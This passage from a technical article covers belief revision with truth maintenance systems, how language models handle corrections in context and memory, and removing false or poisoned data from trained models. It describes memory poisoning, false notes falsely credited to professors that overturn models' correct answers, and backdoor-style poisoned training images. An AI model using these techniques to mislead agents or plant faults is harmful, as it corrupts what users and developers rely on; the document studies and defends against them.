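In the hospital example, the assumptions are that the nurse is right, the symptoms are genuine, and the printout is right. The words of the two reports are premises. Since the reports disagree, {nurse, printout} is a nogood, and so is any larger set that contains it. This leaves six of the eight possible environments.

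| Conclusion | Smallest environments |
|---|---|
| positive | {nurse} |
| test relatives | {nurse} |
| the printout is a misprint | {nurse} |
| negative | {printout} |
| the nurse made a mistake | {printout} |
| book treatment | {nurse}, {symptoms} |

The agent can now work out, without withdrawing anything, what it would believe if it trusted the symptoms and the printout but not the nurse. A conclusion still holds if at least one of its listed environments contains nothing outside {symptoms, printout}. "Negative" and "book treatment" hold, but "test relatives" does not. Measuring residual influence requires comparing a system with one that never received the false observation. De Kleer's labels allow that comparison at any time for conclusions whose reasons are on record.

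Circular reasons are not a problem here. If "positive" and "on the list" support only each other, neither receives an environment, so both labels stay empty.

Permanent withdrawal is less convenient. Deleting a reason directly can mean removing nogoods that depended on it, which may affect every label in the system, and de Kleer calls this a bad idea. The recommended method is to attach an extra assumption to any reason the agent might want to withdraw, then declare that assumption contradictory to withdraw the reason. But the assumption stays contradictory, whatever the agent later infers. If the nurse might still turn out to have been right, the agent should stop using environments that include the assumption about her, without declaring that assumption contradictory. A premise holds in every consistent environment, so an agent that entered "positive" as a premise would again be permanently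 certain of it.

De Kleer had used similar ideas in LOCAL, a program for finding faults in electronic circuits. Its assumptions were that each component worked correctly, so if the measurements contradicted the predictions, at least one component in a particular group was faulty. The best next measurement was the one that would give the most information about the assumptions still untested. A hospital with two conflicting reports could similarly repeat the test, which may be better than any rule for choosing between the reports it already has.

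With n assumptions there are 2^n possible environments. De Kleer still considers the method practical for 1,000 assumptions, because the system stores only the smallest environments and contradictions often show up in small sets. It is hard to construct a problem that forces the system to consider every environment, unless the problem takes that much work to state or has that many solutions. Labels can still become long. A conclusion that needs ten observations, each with two independent sources, has a label containing 2^10, or 1,024, environments. De Kleer notes that the system suits tasks that require all solutions, while an agent that needs only one may do better with a conventional system like Doyle's.

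### Whether an agent should keep its reasons

Doyle's system follows what philosophers call the foundations approach, under which an agent should hold a belief only if the agent has a satisfactory reason for it. Under the coherence approach, which includes AGM revision, a belief's origin does not matter as long as the belief fits with the agent's other beliefs. Gilbert Harman and Peter Gärdenfors argued for coherence, and Doyle replied to them in 1992.

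One argument against storing the reasons for beliefs is psychological. Experiments have found that people rarely remember why they believe something and often keep a belief after its original evidence has been completely discredited. Doyle replies that a useful program need not reason as people do. For a learner that may receive false observations, the experiments arguably support storing reasons, because the learner needs to drop beliefs whose evidence has been discredited.

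Harman also held that a person is justified in continuing to accept something unless there is a special reason not to. Doyle answers that a truth maintenance system can follow this principle too. Whenever a node first comes in, the system could give it an extra reason with an empty inlist and "someone has directly challenged this" on the outlist. But that would defeat the purpose here, because "Test relatives" would stay in after the nurse's statement was withdrawn, as long as nobody had directly challenged that conclusion.

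A coherence theorist could say that the wrong file is a special reason to stop believing "positive". That seems right, but an agent can recognise this reason only if it remembers that "positive" came from the nurse.

Gärdenfors's main objection concerns cost. Keeping track of the sources of beliefs is "intellectually extremely costly", and since people do not often have to withdraw a justification, most beliefs would stay justified anyway. Doyle points out that Gärdenfors gave no figures, and supplies some:

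| Method | Worst-case time for an update |
|---|---|
| stored reasons, all with empty outlists | cubic in the number of beliefs that the reasons mention |
| stored reasons, some with outlists | exponential in that number |
| a fixed entrenchment ranking | exponential in the size of the belief base |

Cubic time means doubling the number of beliefs multiplies the worst case by eight, though Doyle says typical cases take much less. The entrenchment figure leaves out the time needed to update the ranking itself, which AGM theory does not specify, so the coherence approach is not obviously faster. But the hospital network uses an outlist, which puts it in the exponential row, so allowing a report to be undercut may be slow in large networks. Almeida and Casals still think builders of belief-revising agents have overlooked useful lessons in these early systems, whose designers paid close attention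 to running time and incremental updating.

How often an agent has to withdraw a reason depends on its sources. Gärdenfors's estimate may be fair for someone with honest, careful informants, but it is a poor guide for a learner that strangers can write to.

Gärdenfors also argued that an entrenchment ranking already contains the agent's reasons. Under Spohn's definition, p is a reason for q if removing p from the belief set would also remove q. Doyle finds that the definition fails when a belief has two independent reasons. In the hospital, "positive" and "symptoms" each support "book treatment", so removing either one leaves the booking in place, and by the definition neither is a reason for it. After the agent removes "positive", its ranking would have to change to show that the booking now depends on the symptoms alone.

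The ranking is also hard to supply. Someone might want the agent to trust recent reports over old ones, specific claims over general ones, and senior sources over junior ones. These guidelines conflict, and none covers every pair of beliefs. Doyle and Michael Wellman showed that combining them is equivalent to combining voters' preferences, where Kenneth Arrow's theorem rules out any method that meets a few modest conditions. Truth maintenance has the same problem, since backtracking also has to choose which assumption to give up.

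The two sides are closer than they seem. Doyle stresses that an agent can record its reasons without having to act on them every time. A later system by Doyle and Wellman used recorded reasons to revise beliefs only when convenient. A learner could similarly leave most of its beliefs alone and consult the reasons behind them when a source proves false.

### Reasons that nobody recorded

All these methods depend on a complete provenance record, which stores where each belief came from and what the agent derived from it. Suppose a doctor books treatment partly because the nurse sounded worried, but enters only the symptoms as the reason. If what the nurse said is later withdrawn, the system keeps the booking and gives no sign that a reason is missing from the record. Conversely, if the doctor had entered only a test result that was later withdrawn, the system would cancel the booking even though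 the symptoms still justified it.

De Kleer found a version of this problem in reasoning programs that based decisions on the labels or reasons of nodes without telling the truth maintenance system. De Kleer's design therefore requires the program to report every such decision. A program that works by explicit rules can do this, because applying a rule produces the reason to record. It is much harder when a language model draws the conclusions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply truth maintenance to the memories of language model agents, but in their tests annotations supply the links between existing memories, and they leave inferring those links from the text to future work.

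## Correcting what a language model was told in its context or memory

A truth maintenance system can withdraw a conclusion because it stored the reasons for it, but a language model keeps no such record. The model can get a fact from its trained weights, from its context (the text it reads before it writes), or from a memory store (a database outside the model). A program searches the store and copies relevant entries into the context. People usually correct the context by adding a sentence to the conversation, while a correction to the store changes the database itself.

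### Why the old statement stays in the context

Most language models are causal transformers, in which the internal states for each token (a word or part of a word) depend only on that token and the tokens before it. When the model processes later tokens, it uses those states through attention but does not change them.

Suppose the context contains "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The model's states for "Thursday" depend only on the text up to that word, so the correction cannot change them, even if the model reads the whole text again. The context therefore resembles Skyrms's diary, except that entries cannot be deleted. The model can still answer correctly if it gives the correction enough weight when processing the tokens that follow it.

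Ding's test of corrected statements used 200 items of this form, built from ten templates about meeting days, home cities, favourite colours and so on. Each text ended with a prompt such as "To confirm, the meeting is on", and Ding compared the probabilities of "Thursday" and "Monday" as the next word. A word can become more likely just because it appeared recently. In the control, the first sentence was therefore "The dinner is on Thursday", which mentions the same day but says nothing about the meeting. The pull of the old value is the difference between the two versions:

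pull = log of [P(Thursday) / P(Monday)] with the corrected statement − the same quantity in the control.

The pull is measured in natural-log units (nats), and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Eight of the nine models had a pull of 0.6 to 2.3 nats, so the withdrawn statement still acted as virtual evidence for Thursday, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 to 10. A model with such a pull could still answer "Monday". If its odds for Monday were 1,000 to 1 in the control, a pull of 2.3 nats would leave them at 100 to 1. The ninth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, made Thursday less likely than in the control.

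Ding then blocked parts of the models' attention to find out how the old value reached the answer. Blocking attention from the answer to the correction increased the pull in all nine models, as expected. In six of them, blocking attention from the answer to the old statement left the pull intact, but blocking it from all later text removed the pull, so the old value reached the answer through the text that followed the old statement, including the correction. In the other three, including the largest, Llama-3.1-70B, much or all of the pull came directly from the old statement.

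Labelling the statement as an error barely changed its states. When Ding replaced those states with ones computed with "Mistake:" before the statement, at least 72% of the effect remained in every model.

Ding concludes that adding a correction works less well than removing the statement it corrects. But programs often save and reuse the states they have computed. In most of these models, deleting only the states for the old statement would leave traces of it in the states for later text, so the program would have to recompute everything after the deletion.

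### Several turns after the correction

In a real conversation, a correction may be several turns old by the time it matters. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, studied eight models on dialogues in which an assistant looks things up for a user, who sometimes changes a detail of the request. They trained simple classifiers to read values from the models' internal states. Across 304 such changes, the classifiers recovered the old value from its original mention 87% to 90% of the time and the new value from its own mention 89% to 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

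Just before the model acted, however, a classifier identified the current value with only 48% to 58% accuracy. Some models did better than their classifiers. In pairs of dialogues that differed only in which value a final cue made current, Llama-70B chose correctly in both dialogues for 72% of pairs, and Qwen-7B for only 3%.

Dokme and Heck tested whether the old mention still had an effect by preventing the models from using it when processing later text. In each of 214 pairs of dialogues, the same value appeared in the same place, but the user had later replaced it in one of the two. Blocking the mention lowered the value's log-odds by an average of 14.7 when it was still current and 6.3 when the user had replaced it. Some drop is natural in both cases because the value appeared nowhere else. Still, replacing the value reduced the old mention's influence by only a little more than half.

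At the turn when the user changed the value, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four models showed no reliable difference and the other four depended more on the old mention. The test covers only the original mentions of the two values, and later text may also have carried the new value by then. Even so, a correction may become less effective later in the conversation.

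An outside program can correct some of a model's errors. Dokme and Heck added one that checks the model's database query against the dialogue and edits parts of the query. Across five models, it raised the share of exactly correct queries from 32% to 62% and the share of completed tasks from 27% to 37%.

Models also seldom take back their own errors. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, collected wrong answers that a model should have been able to recognise as wrong. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton when asked for a politician born in New York City, although it gives her birthplace correctly when asked separately. They then let the model continue writing after each wrong answer. The best of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters retracted 26% of these answers on one set of questions, and the worst retracted 1.5% on another.

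Yang and Jia trained a classifier on unrelated questions to detect whether a model's internal states represented an answer as correct. The classifier predicted whether the model would retract an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was true, so the models mostly did not retract answers that their internal states at that moment represented as correct. Shifting those states towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of all their answers, but did not make them better at distinguishing wrong answers from correct ones. In one version of the test, Llama-3.1-8B retracted 97% of its wrong answers, but half of its retractions were of correct ones. Training on labelled examples worked better. After it, the same model retracted 85% of its wrong answers on one dataset, and 78% of its retractions were of wrong answers. These results don't cover reasoning models, which often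 retract statements while working through a problem.

### Old facts in a memory store

With a memory store, a program can choose which statements the model reads. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that choice matters. It uses a list of numbered facts, some of them invented, in which a higher-numbered fact replaces a lower-numbered one that it contradicts. For example, the list first names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and later names Thomas Kyd, which then counts as the correct answer. When given the current fact and three unrelated ones for each question, both models tested correctly answered all 74 questions about replaced facts.

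Poikarayil and colleagues then replaced one unrelated fact with the outdated one. Accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, even though the current fact was still there and the instructions explained the numbering. In all 50 new errors, the model gave the outdated value. Many of the outdated values were also true in the real world, so the models may have favoured them partly because of their training. The experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of reading the old fact again.

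With Qwen2.5-7B and a list of 455 facts, raising the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens lowered accuracy from 45% to 32%, even though the retrieved text always included the newest fact.

Suppose an agent has stored a client's budget as $30,000 and then receives a message that the client has raised it to $50,000. One solution is to delete the old figure, but then the agent can't restore it if the message was wrong. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) compares memory designs by when the agent determines which value is current and whether it keeps the value that was replaced.

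| Design | When the new budget arrives | When someone asks for the budget | If $50,000 was a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| archive | adds $50,000 beside $30,000 | the model works out which is current | $30,000 is still there, but nothing marks it as the value to restore |
| overwriting store | replaces $30,000 | the model reads the only value | $30,000 is gone |
| store with provenance records | makes $50,000 current and links it to $30,000 | the model reads the current value | the program follows the link back to $30,000 |

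Stores designed to overwrite old values can also fail to do so. Qin and Lu tested Mem0, a widely used system of this kind, on long lists of changing facts. It replaced the old value for only 8.6% of the changes. As the list grew, the share of changed facts for which it gave the outdated value rose from 44% to 59%. Mem0's designers built it for conversations, not for such lists.

### Revoking an update

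Qin and Lu's own system, P-Mem, keeps provenance records. A language model extracts facts from each message and chooses an operation for each fact. Apart from an operation that only adds support for the current value, these are the choices:

| Operation | Current value afterwards | Status of the other value |
|---|---|---|
| accept | the new value | superseded, meaning out of date |
| reject | the new value | contradicted, meaning wrong from the start |
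| contest | the old value, with a warning | alternative |
| resolve | whichever value a later message supports | contradicted |
| revoke | the value before the revoked one, if any | revoked |

P-Mem never deletes a value. If the client says that the $50,000 figure was an error, without giving the right one, the revoke operation works as follows:

1. It marks $50,000 as revoked and ends the period for which that value applied.
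2. It adds an entry recording the retraction.
3. It follows the link from $50,000 to the value it replaced.
4. It makes that value, $30,000, current again.

A second retraction would go back one more step. If there is no earlier value, the agent has none, as after AGM contraction. Returning to the earlier value is sensible if the mistaken message was the only reason to abandon it. It is less safe if the client's budget had changed and the message only got the amount wrong, because $30,000 is then out of date too. The agent should then have no current value until someone supplies one.

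The test of this operation used 140 cases about the location of a household object. In each case, the system received a false update that the object had moved, then some unrelated events, then a message that the new location was wrong. The message did not name the original location. P-Mem restored the original location in 100% of the cases in which it had recorded the false update. A version that deleted replaced values restored it in 0%, which follows almost directly from its design, since the message did not contain the deleted value.

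A plain archive is a stronger baseline. It recovered the right place in 98% of cases when the retraction came immediately after the error, and in 92% when 32 other events came between them. Keeping the old value therefore accounts for most of the recovery, and the links add the rest. The program must also be able to restore the old value. Graphiti, a system that stores the dates between which each fact applied, kept the first place but never recovered it, because none of its operations could make an ended fact current again.

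The links matter more when a fact changes many times. After eight changes, P-Mem gave the current location every time, while a model reading the archive was right 25% of the time. The archive nearly always retrieved the right events, but it listed them by similarity to the question. Numbering the events in order of arrival raised accuracy to 64%. In a separate test, presenting them in that order raised it to 94%.

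P-Mem was less reliable with ordinary chat histories, where people mention a change in passing. On 78 questions about facts that had changed, answers read from its records of current values were 53% accurate, and 33% contained the outdated value. When the relevant messages were retrieved instead, 69% of answers were accurate and 24% contained the outdated value. A larger model extracted more of the facts but still gave different names to the same attribute, so it stored 20,141 facts under 18,050 headings. P-Mem can't replace an old value with a new one if the two are filed under different names.

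### Memories that depended on the old value

Revoking the stored value of $50,000 corrects the budget, but the agent may have chosen a venue and hired staff based on that figure. P-Mem links a value to the messages that support it and to other values for the same attribute, but it doesn't link the budget to the venue.

PACMI, the system by Wang and colleagues that applies truth maintenance to agent memories, follows links of this other kind. When new evidence replaces a memory, PACMI labels that memory "superseded", any memory it supported "needs verification", and any decision that used such a supported memory "historical only". The agent can still consult all of them when someone asks about the past. Unlike Doyle's system, PACMI doesn't check whether a memory has other support before downgrading it. In the hospital example, it would mark "book treatment" for verification when "positive"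 failed, even though the symptoms still justified the booking.

Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each. Each case had six memories, three of which formed a chain from a replaced fact to a claim to a decision. Annotators supplied the links. PACMI made 3 errors on the 300 questions, compared with 29 for the best alternative. It made 11 errors without the step that passes changes along the chain, but the difference between 3 and 11 was not statistically significant (p = 0.0574).

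The test's design helps explain why. The model read up to five entries at a time from a very small memory, and in 98.7% of questions one of them was the new evidence, so it could often identify what had changed without the labels. A separate check for outdated assumptions in the question mattered much more. Removing it raised errors from 3 to 50 on the 100 questions that contained such assumptions.

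Dependency links should help most when the new evidence is missing from what the model reads. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with simulated conversations. In one of them, an agent verifies a software library that uses a model signed with a particular cryptographic key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key is no longer valid. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent's memory store correctly records that the library passed its check, but the library would fail now. The request names only the library, so a search based on it may not find the earlier warning, which named only the key.

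An agent with a store of separate facts published 62% of the items that had become unsafe in this way. When the retrieved entries included nothing about the failed component, it published 645 of the 657 items it decided on from memory alone. Even when it could read the whole store, it published 25% of the unsafe items.

Tether, a system by Wang, Wu and colleagues, adds one field to each verification result, listing the exact versions of the components the result depends on. The program fills in this field when it stores the result, while the relevant text is still in view. Before the agent reads a result, Tether follows the dependencies through the whole store. If any component has failed, or if the store mentions a newer version of it, Tether shows the result as unsettled and the agent can check again. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of the unsafe items and used 37% fewer checks than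 an agent that verified everything. Discarding every stored result after any failure was equally safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

These figures depend on the conversation stating a dependency alongside the result that relies on it. When the two came up in separate sessions, the agent published between 9.4% and 22.1% of the unsafe items. The links Tether infers are therefore a weaker safeguard than PACMI's supplied links, although Tether almost always captured a link when the dependency and the result appeared together.

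Users may also mention something that makes an earlier fact outdated without pointing this out. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. Nothing the user said contradicts the earlier statement, but an assistant should no longer plan a cycling commute. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, hidden in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens, with three questions about each. One asks whether the old fact still holds, another assumes that it does, and a third asks for help that depends on the new situation. The best model tested, among those available in May 2026, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often found the new information but failed to act on it.

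Some of these scenarios call for more confidence than the evidence seems to justify. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. The intended conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user might be on holiday. An agent with credences could lower its confidence that the user lives there and ask, which would avoid both keeping an outdated belief and dropping one that is still true.

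### Recovering from a poisoned memory

Memory poisoning means putting a false entry in an agent's memory so that it misleads the agent later. The entry can outlast the conversation that produced it, and the agent may use it to write new entries that look like its own conclusions. Deleting the original entry leaves the new ones in place.

Someone has to identify a false entry before it can be corrected. Wang, Wu and colleagues note that recent systems for undoing the effects of a bad memory assume that somebody reports which memory is bad and that the links between memories are already recorded. An attacker has no reason to supply either. An agent could look for entries that fit badly with the rest, as CHILD's monitors did, but several planted entries can support one another.

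The agent then needs to find everything that the false entry affected. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from events that only influence it. A false memory can influence a conclusion without being evidence for it. For example, a planted entry might say that the records office is unreliable, so the agent never asks the office for a patient's result. If its diagnosis then cites only the nurse, a record of its reasons would not connect the diagnosis to the planted entry.

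If the agent kept a record of everything in its context when it wrote each memory, it could find the memories that a planted false entry affected. It would also find many unaffected memories and have to check them again. For conclusions that also had independent evidence, the agent could work out what still follows without the false entry, as a truth maintenance system does. To restore a value that the false entry replaced, the agent needs a copy of that value. Emails already sent and packages already published need a separate remedy.

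The repair also works only if the attacker cannot change the records it relies on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that few systems report any protection against log tampering. No benchmark in the survey tests the whole chain from an agent's sources to its actions, so there is little evidence about how complete such a recovery would be in practice.

### Corrections that are false

A model that readily accepts corrections will also accept false ones. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) tested whether false notes could make one model, Qwen3.5-27B, abandon correct answers. Ni chose 300 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven preliminary trials, then added a note naming a wrong option. A note with a persuasive but false argument raised the error rate from 1% to 67% when it came before the question. The rate was 40% when the same note came after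 the answer options. A note with no argument caused more errors after the options than before the question.

The note's claimed source affected the error rate more than the message it appeared in. Attributing the note to a professor or the session's organiser, instead of another participant, raised the error rate by about 10 percentage points without an argument and 25 with one. Moving the note between the user's message and the system message, which normally comes from whoever set up the model, changed the rate by only 3 to 6 points when the note's position relative to the question stayed the same. This is awkward for security because a program can verify which channel a message came through, but anyone can falsely attribute a note to a professor.

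Ni also tested whether an earlier answer protects the model, using 100 harder questions that the model had answered correctly in three to five of the seven trials. The advice came either without an earlier answer or after the model's own reasoning and answer.

| Advice | No earlier answer in view | Own earlier answer in view |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers lost after a wrong note | 27.6% | 1.9% |
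| Correct answers lost after a wrong note with a false argument | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| Wrong answers fixed after a correct note | 80.2% | 23.3% |
| Wrong answers fixed after a correct note with a true argument | 95.0% | 71.4% |

Seeing its earlier answer made the model harder to mislead but also harder to correct. The answer was similarly protective against misleading advice when Ni presented it as another participant's solution, so the effect did not depend on the model regarding the answer as its own. Arguments helped the model somewhat to tell good advice from bad, since a true argument still fixed most wrong answers while a false one overturned about a fifth of the correct ones. But a false argument was far more likely to mislead the model than a bare assertion, so asking for reasons is only a partial defence.

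Other models may resist better. Ni cites a test by Abhinav Kumar and Paras Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but fewer than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried to persuade six models over several turns and found that the smallest, Llama 3.2-3B, was extremely compliant.

A false retraction can do lasting damage in a memory store. P-Mem generally follows the latest message, and Qin and Lu leave conflicts between sources of different authority to future work, so an attacker could revoke a true value as easily as an honest user could revoke a false one. P-Mem keeps the revoked value, so a later message can restore it, but the agent may act on the wrong value before then.

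The contest operation is safer when two reports disagree and there is no reason to prefer either. Qin and Lu tested it with 140 pairs of conflicting reports about where an object was. P-Mem kept both locations and flagged the conflict every time. After a later check settled which location was right, it answered correctly in 97.9% of cases, compared with 57.1% for an archive. An attacker can still create doubt by sending a conflicting report, as with any rule that suspends judgement on conflict, but can't replace the true value with a single message.

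Tether limits the harm in a different way, by never turning a warning about one component into a failing result for the things that depend on it. If someone falsely reports that a key is no longer valid, Tether marks the library's earlier pass as unsettled, and the agent can run the check again. But even if the library passes again, Tether marks its result as unsettled every time the agent reads it, as long as the store records the key as failed. The false report can cause an extra check at each later request, and it might delay a release if the agent has no checks left.

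## Removing a false observation from a trained model

A language model may also have learned a false observation during training, and editing its context or memory store won't remove it. Suppose a hospital trains a model on thousands of patient records and later discovers that some of the test results were false. Training on those records changed the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, and no weight corresponds to a single record.

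### Why there is no entry to delete

Most models learn by gradient descent. For each small batch of examples, the training program measures the model's error, called the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that would increase the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss.

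The gradient depends on the current weights as well as on the examples, so each example affects how the model responds to all the later ones. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the value of each example. A false example of 10 moves it to 5, and a true example of 2 then moves it to 3.5. Without the false example, it would have ended at 1. Someone with a log of the training could subtract the false example's original step of 5, but that would give −1.5, which is as far from 1 as 3.5 was. The true example had already undone half of the false one's effect, so the right amount to subtract is 2.5.

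That amount is easy to calculate for one weight. In a large network, it depends on every later batch, and the only general way to find it exactly is to rerun the later training. Exact subtraction worked for the counts in a beta distribution because they don't depend on the order of the observations.

### What removal is meant to match

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines machine unlearning as removing the influence of a specified part of the training data, called the forget set. The result is compared with a model trained from scratch on the remaining data. Training is partly random, for example in the order of the examples, so retraining twice gives two different models. Exact unlearning therefore means that the removal procedure produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining would.

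Retraining meets this standard by definition, but it takes nearly as much computation as the original training. A developer who plans ahead can reduce that computation with a method that Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed. The developer splits the data into shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions, for instance by a vote. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model for its shard. The result exactly matches a sharded system that never saw the example, although such a system may be less accurate than one model trained on all the data. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* that methods of this kind become much less efficient as the number of deletions grows. For example, 20 bad examples scattered at random across 20 shards would affect about 13 of the shards.

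Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights and aims to end up close to a retrained model. One common definition of "close" uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set S of possible models:

P(the unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(the retrained model is in S) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no probability is more than about 11% higher for one than for the other. Most methods for deep networks come without such a guarantee, so researchers have to test how close they get.

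Yoon and colleagues object that researchers now also use "unlearning" for methods with a different aim, such as training a model to refuse certain questions. Refusals can be useful, but a model that never saw the data might have no reason to refuse.

### When developers know only some of the bad examples

A developer who discovers poisoned data has probably found only part of it. If they retrain on the remaining data, the new model can learn the same fault again from the poison they missed. This problem doesn't arise when someone asks a company to delete their private data, because they can usually say which records are theirs, and the remaining data is harmless.

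Goel and colleagues named this problem corrective unlearning. Given only a sample of the bad examples, the aim is to restore correct outputs on the affected inputs without making the model worse on other inputs. Removing false data should make the model more accurate, whereas deleting true data for privacy usually makes it less accurate.

Goel and colleagues tested removal methods on image classifiers. In one experiment, 1% of the training images (500 out of 50,000 on one dataset) had a small added pattern and a wrong label, so that the model misclassified any image containing the pattern. They then gave each removal method between 10% and 100% of the bad images. Even when the developer knew 80% of them, retraining without those images did not remove the fault, because the remaining 100 (0.2% of the data) were enough for the model to learn it again.

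In a second experiment, half the cats and half the dogs had their labels swapped. Retraining worked steadily better as the developer identified more of the wrong labels. A few examples can apparently teach a model to react to a distinctive pattern, but how much it confuses two classes depends on how many labels are wrong.

One method, selective synaptic dampening, handled the added pattern better than retraining did. It finds weights that matter much more for the known bad examples than for the rest of the data, and shrinks them. It needed only 10% of the bad images, but on that dataset it lowered accuracy on unaffected images by about nine percentage points. It did not help with the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues think this is because a few weights produce most of the response to the pattern, while many contribute to the confusion between cats and dogs.

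In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) made the method less sensitive to errors in estimating which weights matter. On average, across tests in which the developer knew of anywhere from one to all of the poisoned images, their version restored the correct answer for 93.7% of the poisoned images, compared with 83.4% for the original method and 40.7% for retraining. It also reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.7 to 1.4 percentage points.

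### Tracing a fault to its source

A developer could instead start from the model's bad behaviour and look for the training examples that caused it. This resembles the backtracking in a truth maintenance system, except that nobody recorded the links between examples and behaviour, so the program has to estimate them. One way is to use an influence function, which approximates how much the loss on one output would change if a given training example had counted slightly more or less.

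Influence functions alone often fail to find poisoned examples in deep networks. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, improved them with a comparison:

1. The developer starts with one image that the model has misclassified because of the poison.
2. A program estimates the influence of every training example on that output.
3. It gives the image a random label, alters it by blurring, rotating or recolouring it, and estimates the influences again.
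4. After many such alterations, it flags the training examples whose influence fell sharply nearly every time.

The alterations break the connection between the poison and the bad output, but they have no consistent effect on the influence of clean examples.

Li and colleagues tested their method for flagging poisoned examples against three kinds of poisoning on two image datasets. Retraining without the flagged examples reduced the attack's success rate below 5% in all six cases, while the best rival methods did so in three. The method also flags many clean examples. In one case it flagged all 500 poisoned images and about 3,300 clean ones, so only 13% of the flagged images were poisoned. Retraining still gave an accurate model, but removal methods that push the weights away from the flagged examples made the model less accurate.

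In another case, the method found only 19% of the poisoned images. Removing the flagged images and retraining still ended the attack completely, while removing the other 81% had no effect. So the 80% figure from Goel and colleagues is not a general threshold. It comes from a setting where the developer knew a random sample of the bad examples, and which examples a developer finds can matter more than how many.

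Someone still has to notice a bad output first, and poisoned data that affects the model only on unusual inputs may not produce one for a long time. In the case just described, starting from a known poisoned training image instead of a bad output did not work.

### When developers know all of them

Without retraining, even a complete list of the bad examples may not be enough to remove their effect. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight approximate unlearning methods on an image classifier and on a version of the language model GPT-2, with 355 million weights, that judged whether film reviews were positive. Each method was given every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. None matched retraining against every kind of poison.

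One kind was meant to lower accuracy in general. With 2.5% of the images poisoned, the results for the image classifier were:

| Treatment | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| none | 69.6% |
| more training on the clean data | 86.7% |
| retraining only the last layers | 43.3% |
| gradient ascent on the poisoned data | 10.0%, the same as guessing |
| full retraining without the poison | 89.2% |

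More training on clean data repaired most of the damage here, but it typically failed against poison aimed at particular inputs. The model's overall accuracy still looked normal in those cases, so a developer who checked nothing else would have concluded that the problem was gone.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler linear models. Poisoned examples moved the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples did, so there was more to undo. They also moved the weights almost at right angles to the steps that clean data produces, so further training on clean data did little to move the weights back.

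The usual check, a membership inference test, also gave the wrong result. This test takes an unusually low loss on an example as a sign that the example was in the training data. Most of the eight methods did well on it. Pawelczyk and colleagues then used a more sensitive test. They added known random noise to some training examples and later measured whether the model's gradients still correlated with that noise. By this measure, none of the methods had fully removed the examples.

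### Running the training in reverse

Gradient ascent, which did so badly in the table, reverses the training step to raise the model's loss on the forget set. Many methods combine it with ordinary training on the rest of the data. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) shows that this combination can go wrong whenever the forget set and the remaining data are related.

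A small case of their analysis shows the problem. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and each of 100 training examples supports the same correct conclusion, with a loss of e^(−w). A penalty of 0.05 × w² limits the weight, and the best value of w is then about 1.75. If someone asks for ten of the examples to be deleted, retraining on the other 90 also gives 1.75, because the average loss is the same, so the original model needs no change. The combined method, however, minimises the average loss on the 90 minus the average loss on the ten, plus the penalty. The two averages cancel, leaving only the penalty, so w goes to 0.

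The same thing happens with larger models when the forget set is a random sample. A model retrained without those examples should do about as well on them as on any other new data. For 1,000 random examples, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues' bound implies that the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more is below 1.4%. A method that makes the model do badly on them moves it away from the retrained model. Further training on the remaining data cannot always repair this, because the weights may have settled on a different, worse solution.

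In experiments on image classifiers, most runs either hardly changed the original model or broke it. A few runs on a set of ten random images seemed to succeed, but only with the right step size and stopping point. A developer could not have identified these without already having a set of retrained models to compare against.

Poisoned examples are often unlike the rest of the data, so removing them with gradient ascent may do less damage. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies ascent to models that summarise text. The method takes at most 50 small steps on the detected examples and stops early if summaries of clean text get noticeably worse. Summary quality fell by less than 0.006 on a standard 0-to-1 measure of word overlap. This shows that ascent can spare a model's other abilities, but it doesn't measure how much of the poison's influence remained.

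### Working without the bad data

Two recent methods need less information about what to remove. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, save the gradient for the whole dataset when training ends. The total loss is a sum over examples, so a simple subtraction gives the gradient for data that the developer has since deleted:

gradient for the forget set = gradient for all the data − gradient for the data that remains.

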